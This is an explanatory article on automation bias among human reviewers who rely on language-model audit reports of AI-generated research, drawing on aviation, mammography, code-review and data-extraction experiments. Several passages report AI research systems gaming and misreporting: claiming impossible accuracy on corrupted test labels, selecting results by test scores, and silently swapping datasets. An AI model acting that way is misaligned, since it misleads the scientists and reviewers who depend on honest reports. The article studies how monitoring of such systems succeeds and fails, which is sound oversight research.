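# Automation bias in human reviewers who rely on language-model audit reports

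## What a machine audit report is and what the human reviewer does with it

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s, mostly in aviation, where cockpit computers had begun to alert pilots to faults and recommend responses. A similar situation now arises in science. AI systems produce research papers with their code and logs, language models check that material for faults, and a human scientist decides whether to rely on the research, often with little to go on beyond the language model's written findings.

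The *auditor* is the language model, with its tools, that examines the research, and the *audit report* is the text it writes. The *reviewer* is the human who reads the report and makes the decision. A *flag* is one problem named in the report, and it is a *false flag* if that problem does not exist. The *unflagged part* is all the code, logs, data and claims in which the report identifies no problem. A *clean report* identifies no serious problem. The reviewer can uphold a false flag, overlook a real defect in the unflagged part, or become more confident after a clean report than the audit justifies.

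### From the AI system to the decision

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, invited papers with an AI system as first author. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes one such paper. The AI system tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, could detect unsafe behaviour. The first experiments failed, and the system then investigated why. It found that well-aligned models refuse in nearly the same words each time, and the measure scores that consistency as safe, so stronger alignment made detection worse. The paper was submitted with its code and passed a code audit and correctness checks before AI and human reviewers assessed it. The human reviewer praised "a clear and reproducible failure mode". The conference accepted it as a borderline accept, one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions.

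A reviewer at that last stage can accept, reject or investigate, and investigating means opening the files, rerunning something or asking for what is missing. A passed audit may matter a good deal for a borderline paper, because a reviewer with no time to run the code has little other reason to believe it does what the paper claims.

The auditor's work varies between schemes. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published machine-learning results, the auditor treats the agent's final report as unverified claims. It traces every number to the program run that produced it, checks that the run used the right data and protocol, and recomputes scores from the saved outputs when the record is inconclusive. It never reruns the research. *CrossAudit* (2026) also requires the auditor to come from a different vendor than the AI system under audit. *Trust, but verify, audit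 and attribute* (2026) has the auditor first write down the exact claim it must verify, in the author's own words, so that it cannot switch to an easier one.

People use a machine auditor because there is so much material to check. A single run in *RECLAIM* produces dozens to hundreds of rounds of tool use, plus logs and outputs, which the auditor processes in minutes. That volume also makes the human reviewer unlikely to repeat the work.

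### Why the auditor reads code and logs

The finished manuscript is a poor place to look for the faults that AI systems introduce. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a task description into a complete machine-learning paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, to rule out memorised answers. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid method should reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs and 97.48% in a fourth.

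In several runs, one system used a subset of the supplied data or generated a new dataset, and the resulting papers sometimes left this out. It had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in this way in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The logs recorded that it used synthetic data to speed up training or prototyping. Someone with only the manuscript would see a good result on the stated benchmark.

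Selective reporting is just as hard to detect from outside. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then reversed the candidates' test scores while leaving their training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. The system was therefore using test results to choose what to report, which inflates the reported results. Only the log preserves the experiments it rejected.

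The same paper then measures how much the extra material helps an auditor. The experiment used a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash line and covered four kinds of fault: poorly chosen benchmarks, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selection after the fact. There were 200 projects for each kind, half with the fault and half without.

| What the auditor received | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Overall accuracy |
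|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code raised its detection rate from 47% to 83% for leakage and from 32% to 67% for after-the-fact selection. It still flagged three in ten sound projects, so a reviewer could not simply adopt its verdicts.

These rates have three limitations. Some faults, such as leakage and metric misuse, were rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Each prompt also told the auditor which fault to look for. The model dates from spring 2025, so the absolute figures are old. The gap between the two rows is more likely to last, because no model can recover a choice from a manuscript that omits it.

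Auditors often lack some of this material. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 runnable AI research systems and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. An auditor who has the code but no trace can still catch a faulty data split but has little chance of finding the discarded experiments.

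### The parts of a report and the decisions they can sway

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on a paper about catalyst discovery has a typical layout. The auditor was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The report opens with a summary, assigns one risk level to the whole submission (here "CRITICAL"), and lists red flags with the evidence for each. Other report formats grade each flag by severity and state the audit's scope.

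| Part | What it contains | What it can sway |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The main findings in a paragraph | Whether the reviewer reads on, and in what frame of mind |
| Risk level | One grade for the whole submission | Acceptance or rejection, and how much time the reviewer spends |
| Flags with severity | Individual problems, graded | Which problems the reviewer opens first and which count as fatal |
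| Evidence | File names, line numbers, quoted code | Whether the reviewer upholds a flag without looking further |
| Scope | What the auditor examined and what it left out | Whether the reviewer checks the unflagged part |

Good evidence makes a flag quick to check. In the catalyst report, the leading flag points to ten lines of one file, where the program sets a material's formation energy to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. The paper should have calculated that energy with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method. A reviewer can open the file and check this in a minute.

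Other flags offer no such shortcut. A report of the same date, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on a system that fabricates papers to test AI reviewers, gives a "HIGH" risk level partly because the code calls for models named "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", which according to the report do not exist in OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI had released all four by August 2025, two months before the audit. Presumably the auditor's training data ended too early to include them. Nothing in the submission would have exposed this false flag; the reviewer had to know better. (The same report also complains that the submission contained no results, a separate matter that a look at the folder would settle.)

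The evidence cited in an audit report can support a criticism and still misreport the manuscript. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a machine reviewer that logs its findings about a manuscript and cites log entries for each criticism. Two human experts checked 120 of these criticisms. The cited entries supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the manuscript, with misread table cells among the main causes of error. A human reviewer who checks a flag only against the auditor's notes will therefore miss some errors that checking the original table would catch.

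The risk level is the part of an audit report that people are most likely to read on its own. *Paper Submissions*, the public table of the Agents4Science conference, has a column for the audit result beside the human and AI review scores, with the full report one click away. Severity grades can also determine when a human steps in. Under *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, a critical deviation halts the audit until the human decides, while a lesser one does not. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* instead leaves severity to people, along with novelty and the decision to publish, and limits machines to running checks, exposing discrepancies and stating their scope and uncertainty. This division seems safer, because a grade already contains a judgement that the reviewer is supposed to make.

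A scope statement matters most when the auditor finds nothing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports an audit that found "no substantive mismatch within those checks" and adds that this does not replace a separate audit of the paper's claims. One of the checks, under the heading of citation authenticity, verified that the cited files existed and that the article cited each of them. It did not test whether the cited works support the article's statements, but a reviewer who read only the heading could easily suppose that it had.

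### Automation bias and the terms around it

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two errors. A *commission error* is acting on wrong machine advice, such as rejecting a sound paper because of a false flag. An *omission error* is missing a real problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency*, which overlaps with automation bias, is monitoring a process less well when a machine is also monitoring it. In an audit, both complacency and automation bias lead reviewers to leave files unopened.

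Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms *misuse*, for overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, for neglect of automation that would have helped. Frequent false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the machine's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

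People can also trust a system's alerts more or less than they trust its silence. Work on cockpit alerts separates *compliance*, what people do when an alert sounds, from *reliance* in a narrower sense, what they do while it is silent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* (2007), false alarms mainly erode compliance and missed events mainly erode reliance. A reviewer who has seen several false flags may therefore grow sceptical of flags but trust the unflagged part as much as before.

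If nineteen of an auditor's last twenty flags of some kind were correct, it is sensible for the reviewer to uphold the next one after a brief look, even though this will occasionally be a mistake. The reviewer is biased when they give the auditor more weight than its accuracy justifies, for instance by upholding a flag against contrary evidence in plain view. A single wrong acceptance isn't enough to distinguish bias from sensible reliance, which requires three rates: the *detection rate* (s), the share of real defects that the auditor flags; the *unaided rate* (h), the share that a reviewer finds without a report; and the *residual rate* (u), the share of auditor-missed defects that a reviewer finds after reading the report. If u is well below the share of those same defects that the reviewer would have found unaided, the report has made the reviewer worse at finding them, even if it helped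 elsewhere.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that became the classic demonstration of both errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is apparently the same study in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

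Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and a wrong directive on six others. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unprompted events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). In the terms above, h on these events was about 97% and u about 59%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six.

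In the NASA report, aided students responded correctly to more of the 100 events than unaided students did, 88.67 against 83.68. The published abstract concludes that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events where the aid worked, aided students responded correctly to 83.03 and unaided students to 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the other 12, subtraction gives 5.64 against 11.83, a loss of about 6. The loss per event when the aid failed was therefore roughly four times the gain per event when it worked. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have been worse than none, though people with a worse aid would presumably have watched their gauges more closely.

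The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Too much belief in the aid does not seem to explain the errors, because the students put its reliability at giving notice of events at about 81%, when it was 94%. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn on similar grounds that the word "over-reliance" suggests one cause for a problem that may have several, and so can lead to remedies, such as more training, that do not address them all.

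### Who took part in the research

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested scientists who use audit reports to check AI-generated research. The existing evidence from scientists is mostly accounts of particular cases and checks on the auditor. In *RECLAIM*, for example, three human graders scored 396 runs without seeing the auditor's scores. Their scores are therefore a fair standard for judging the auditor, but they can't show how its findings would have influenced the graders.

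Evidence on trained professionals comes from related work on clinicians reading scans with decision software, developers reading machine comments on code, and pilots. Professional training does not remove automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which the experimenters reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all of them still shut down an engine because of a false computer message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. This suggests that reviewers' accounts of their own checking are weak evidence of what they do.

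Skitka's students were lay participants, and their percentages do not transfer to a scientist with an audit report. The students had to respond within seconds while managing a joystick, whereas a reviewer has days, knows the field and can run the code, which should help. But the students could verify the aid by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. A reviewer who doubts a clean report has to check thousands of lines of code without any infallible instrument to consult. If people skip a check that takes a glance, there is little reason to expect them to make one that takes an afternoon, unless the procedure requires it.

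## Accepting and anchoring on the issues the report flags

To handle a flag properly, a reviewer has to understand the reported problem, look at the evidence, and decide whether the problem is real and how much it matters. An audit report provides a ready answer for each step: a heading that names the problem, a file name and line number, an explanation, and a severity grade. A reviewer can use these to start checking or accept them instead of checking, and it is hard to tell from the decision afterwards which the reviewer did.

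The severity grade on a flag can also bias a reviewer through *anchoring*, psychologists' term for the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion even after finding reasons to move away from it. A reviewer who disagrees with half of a flag can still choose a severity close to the report's grade.

### One false flag from start to finish

The Agents4Science audit of submission 284, dated 14 October 2025, contains the false flag about OpenAI model names under the heading "API Configuration Requires Non-Existent Model Names". The heading combines the claim that a configuration file in the code asks for four models by name with the claim that OpenAI offers no models with those names. A reader in a hurry treats these as one problem and looks for only one piece of evidence.

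The report gives a file name and two line numbers. A reviewer who opens the file and finds the names there has confirmed only the claim about the code. A false flag with accurate citations may therefore be harder to catch than one without citations, because even a reviewer who checks them is reassured.

According to the report, "o3" and "o4-mini" are not real names, because OpenAI uses names such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo". This explanation also sounds informed, and a reviewer from chemistry or economics may have no reason to doubt it. Yet a search of about two minutes would show that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, and GPT-5 on 7 August. The report's statement that the models do not exist "as of January 2025" is also a clue, because OpenAI's public interface offered none of the four that month. The auditor applied nine-month-old information to an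 October submission and graded the problem CRITICAL.

The mistake appears in eight places in the report: the summary, its own flag, a flag about empty access keys, the reasons for doubting that the results can be reproduced, a list of inconsistencies, the advice to reviewers, the questions for the authors, and the final assessment. All eight rest on one belief, but a reviewer could easily take them as separate evidence for it. The report advises reviewers to ask whether the names are internal codenames, private models or typos, but does not raise the possibility that the auditor is out of date.

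Some of the severity grades are also odd, because three of the seven red flags are for things that the report's text treats as normal for this submission. For instance, the empty access keys are graded HIGH, although the text describes this as "expected for submitted code". (Publishing code with the keys left in would be a security mistake.) Anyone who skims the labels will count the empty keys as a serious fault.

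Even if the reviewer looks up the model names and strikes out the flag, they still have to decide whether to keep the overall HIGH label. Another CRITICAL flag, that the submission contains no experimental results and only links to an outside site, might justify the label on its own. But the report doesn't show how much each flag contributed, so the reviewer must either regrade the submission or keep the label, which is less work.

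It is unknown how much the fluent prose adds to these effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept machine advice, but found no study that tested this directly. Two related points have better evidence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more when advice is harder to check, and an explanation can raise their trust in wrong advice.

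### How experts respond to wrong advice

The nearest evidence on how a scientist would treat a false flag comes from doctors.

In an experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

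| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones but still misjudged over half the cases. A reviewer's record with a usually accurate auditor may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they will handle false flags.

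A BI-RADS category is more like a severity grade than a claim about a line of code, because the reader judges a whole image and no single fact settles the answer. So the percentages are probably a better guide to how people treat severity grades than to how they treat a flag that a web search can refute, like the one about model names.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial with advice from a real language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

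*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those given altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). The raw gap of about 14 points is an average over six cases, and the altered advice contained errors in only three of them. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in them was about 29 points. The doctors were also free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

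The trial had no group without AI training, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that participants were still quite prone to error after 20 hours of training.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so each gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A baseline with no advice would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline, and accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

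The closest experiment to giving reviewers an inflated severity grade was done with teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score and let them revise it. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from AI.

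The comparison is with a score from another person, so it measures only how much more teachers defer to AI. The total effect of an unfair score, whoever gave it, could be larger. Teachers also grade for a living, whereas a scientist may never have had to decide whether an unpinned software version is a HIGH or a MEDIUM problem.

### The work of disagreeing

In some review procedures, a reviewer must explain why they dismiss a flag but can uphold one without extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this kind of imbalance. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The participants had to judge whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, with errors modelled on those that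 language models make.

The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

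Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer figures incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. The likely reason is effort, since "correct" took one click and "incorrect" meant finding another number in the table. Survey researchers had already seen this in respondents, who learn which answer leads to follow-up questions and give it less often.

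Overall accuracy did not fall with the typing requirement. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that allowed for participants' characteristics. With the requirement, people accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones, which made up for it. Neither score is much better than the 57% that someone would have got by calling all seven figures wrong without reading them.

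The outcome depends on what share of the suggestions are right. If most of an auditor's flags are false, a procedure that nudges reviewers towards agreement will do more harm than it did here. If a procedure instead requires reviewers to reproduce a defect before upholding the flag, agreeing takes extra work, and reviewers will probably uphold fewer of the true flags.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped or invented digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. On one table the suggested figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

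A scientist would do better on such items within their own field. But a single audit report may comment on statistics, software libraries, hardware and data licences, so an expert reviewer is in roughly the same position as these online workers for many of its flags.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures than the sceptics did. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably hold favourable views and may miss errors when they evaluate automated systems. Those researchers are also the natural reviewers for AI-generated papers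 on machine learning.

The bonus had no consistent effect. The study also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes participants would have made on their own.

### How many flags are false

How readily a reviewer should agree depends on how often the auditor is right. In an early attempt to measure this for code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid programmers to insert bugs into the code so they would know what there was to find.

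CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. Longer lists of problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one.

Some contractors edited lists of comments written by CriticGPT. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. On a set of naturally occurring bugs, the edited lists contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's original lists, but more than the lists contractors wrote unaided.

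Later models still reject sound code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions, each with a description of what the function should do, and asked whether the code met the description. Every task came in a correct version and a faulty one. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. On HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, it gave these results:

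| What the model had to produce | Correct functions rejected | Faulty functions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.44% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 34.1% | 1.21% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation and a fix | 36.0% | 0.61% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made the model stricter with both correct and incorrect code. GPT-4o, an older model, changed far more, with its rejection rate for correct functions rising from 26.2% to 73.2%. A third model rejected slightly fewer correct functions when it had to give an explanation. Audit reports consist largely of explanations, so the rates with explanations are the relevant ones.

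What these rates mean for a reviewer depends on how common real defects are. Write *d* for the share of items with a real defect, *f* for the share of sound items that the auditor flags, and *s*, as before, for the detection rate. Then

share of flags that are true = *s·d* / (*s·d* + *f·*(1 − *d*))

In the last row of the table, *s* is about 99% and *f* is 36%. If half of all functions are faulty, about 73% of the flags are true. If one function in ten is faulty, 100 functions produce about 10 true flags and 32 false ones, so only 23% are true. The auditor's *s* and *f* are the same in both cases, but a reviewer who learned to trust its flags on code with many faults would trust them far too much on code with few.

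Several things limit how far these rates apply to current audits. Frontier models have improved since September 2025. The five models also judged the code only by reading it, whereas an auditor with tools can run it. Running the code should help a lot. When Jin and Chen tested both the original function and the model's proposed fix, and overturned rejections that the tests did not support, Claude's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. (The 46.0% comes from a separate run, so it differs from the figure in the table.) Some of the models' objections may also have been fair, because the "correct" function followed only one of several reasonable readings of the description.

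Of the 4,190 explanations given for false rejections, 48.2% were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% were claims that the code broke a requirement that the description did not contain. A reviewer can search the description for an invented requirement, but a vague claim about logic is much harder to dismiss, because the reviewer has to check that the code works, which they hoped the audit had already done.

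The explanation sometimes contradicts the verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 such cases with GPT-4o, and in 93% of them the model rejected the code but gave an explanation that defended it. A reviewer who read only the verdict in those cases would accept a flag that the explanation contradicts.

### Dismissing true flags after false ones

A reviewer who is tired of false flags may start dismissing every flag. At the rates above, with one function in ten faulty, this would be correct for about three flags in four, but it would also discard every defect the auditor had found.

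Research on cockpit alerts suggests that this is a real risk, since false alarms made people less responsive to later alerts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. But in the emissions experiment, participants who began with three wrong figures treated the next seven much like everyone else did, with at most a slight rise in the number of correct figures they rejected.

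That result may not apply well to audit reports. Apparently nobody told the participants that the first three figures were wrong, so anyone who missed the errors had no reason to become less trusting. The task also covered only ten tables. A scientist who has spent three afternoons disproving an auditor's claims has had a more memorable experience of its failures.

The damage can also occur within a single report. A reviewer who works with language models every day would see at once that the flag about "gpt-5" is wrong, and might well stop taking the rest of the report seriously, including the correct flag above it about the missing results.

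A correct flag can come with a wrong explanation. In Jin and Chen's experiment, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval function, its explanation matched the symptom, such as incorrect output, in 97.5% of cases, but matched the underlying type of bug in only 65.0%. Another language model did the matching, so these figures are approximate. A reviewer who checks the named cause and finds nothing wrong could reasonably conclude that the flag is false. To verify the flag, they would have to run the function and see whether it fails.

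McAleese and colleagues report the best sign that people can separate true flags from false ones. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments removed invented problems, and their final lists still caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. However, they had about fifty minutes for each short piece of code, whereas the audit of submission 284 covers roughly 3,000 lines.

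## Missing problems in the parts the report does not flag

A reviewer who handles every flag correctly has still dealt only with the defects the auditor found. To find the others, the reviewer must read the unflagged code, logs and claims that the auditor has already gone through. An audit report can therefore raise the number of defects a reviewer finds by pointing to some of them, or lower it by discouraging the search for the rest.

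### How a report can leave the reviewer worse off

The reviewer's total detection *D*, the share of all real defects that they find, depends on the detection rate *s*, the residual rate *u* and the share *a* of true flags that they uphold:

*D* = *s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*u*

Suppose an auditor flags 40% of defects and a reviewer upholds 90% of the true flags, so that upheld flags account for 36 of every 100 defects. Without a report, this reviewer would have found 50 (*h* = 0.5). To match that with the report, the reviewer needs to find another 14 of the 60 defects the auditor missed, which is a residual rate *u* of about 0.23. If *u* is any lower, the reviewer finds fewer defects than they would have without the report. At *u* = 0.1, for instance, they find 42 instead of 50.

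The reviewer would probably not notice this loss. They would have confirmed 36 real problems and found six more, with no way of knowing which others they would normally have caught.

The break-even value of *u* is (*h* − *s·a*) / (1 − *s*). For the same reviewer, it is 0.40 if the auditor flags 20% of defects and 0.10 if it flags 50%. If the auditor flags more than about 56%, the upheld flags alone cover more defects than the reviewer would have found unaided, so the report can't lower the total even if the reviewer reads nothing else.

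### The right baseline

Subtracting *u* from *h* may overstate the bias, because the defects that an auditor misses may be harder for everyone to find. The reviewer would then have missed many of them even without the report.

To allow for this, write *c* for the share of auditor-caught defects that the reviewer would find unaided, and *m* for the share of auditor-missed defects that the reviewer would find unaided. Then

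*h* = *s·c* + (1 − *s*)·*m*

and the bias is *m* − *u*, which compares the same defects with and without the report. In the example above, *c* could be 0.8 and *m* 0.3, or *c* could be 0.2 and *m* 0.7, since both give an *h* of 0.5. If *u* is 0.3, the report has cost the reviewer nothing on these defects in the first case and 40 percentage points in the second. Subtracting *u* from *h* gives 20 points in both.

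There is some evidence that people and models find the same bugs hard. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from 1,000 bugs in open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were found later. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the caught bugs in its top five comments, but only 64.2% of the missed ones.

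So the human reviewers had caught about 55% of the bugs that the model named (*c* = 0.55) and 36% of those that it didn't (*m* = 0.36). The overall *h* of 0.5 reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers usually are. A reviewer who read the model's comments and then found 36% of the remaining bugs would show no bias, even though *u* would be 14 points below *h*.

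The difference can also go the other way. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. If people and models tend to find different problems, *m* is higher than *h*, and subtracting *u* from *h* understates the bias.

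Calculating *m* or *u* requires knowing where the defects are. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* makes this point about clinical trials, where radiologists don't learn that they missed a cancer unless it shows up later. The useful experiments therefore rely on cases with known answers.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The clearest measurement of this kind comes from mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram that may be abnormal. The marks are like the flags in an audit report, and the rest of the image is like the unflagged part.

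In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues asked 20 British film readers to use computer-aided detection (CAD) software while deciding which of 60 women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers had chosen cases so that the software missed 20 of these cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong places. Another 19 readers then judged the same films without the software.

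| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |

These figures fit the formula. The software's detection rate was one third, *a* was 0.81, and *u*, averaged over the 20 missed cancers, was about 0.39. That gives a total of 53%, compared with the reported 52%. For the readers without CAD, *c* was 0.90 and *m* was about 0.57, so *h* is 68%, as reported.

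The bias, *m* − *u*, was therefore about 18 percentage points. Subtracting *u* from *h* would have given 29 points, so more than a third of the apparent harm arises because the software missed cancers that were hard to see. Judging by the opinions of six experienced readers, six of those cancers may have been impossible to see. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded those six, readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

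It is less certain how much of the gap the software caused. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, though neither overall difference was statistically significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects that reluctance, the software would account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

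The instructions may also have mattered. They told readers to study the films as usual before looking at the software's output, but also to pay particular attention to the marked areas.

All the readers with CAD had used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed roughly a third of the cancers, compared with two thirds in the new set. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire about this. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

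It is hard for reviewers to learn how far to trust an auditor. They can discover a false flag by checking it, but they usually get no feedback when the auditor misses a defect. A reviewer could work with an auditor for months and become expert at spotting its false flags without learning what it misses.

Later experiments had similar results. *The message matters* reports that people miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them than when they work without CAD.

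The effect could well be larger for a scientist with an audit report, who can accept or reject a paper without opening any files. A mammogram reader has to look at the images to make any decision, and there are only four per woman.

### Developers with and without a machine's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a code audit. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience produced 72 reviews of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and these ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most concerned structure, documentation or maintainability, but some were logic errors.

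Each developer worked under up to three conditions. In one, they reviewed the program from scratch. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4, and could keep, change, delete or add comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT reword it, but told participants it was automatically generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

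| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

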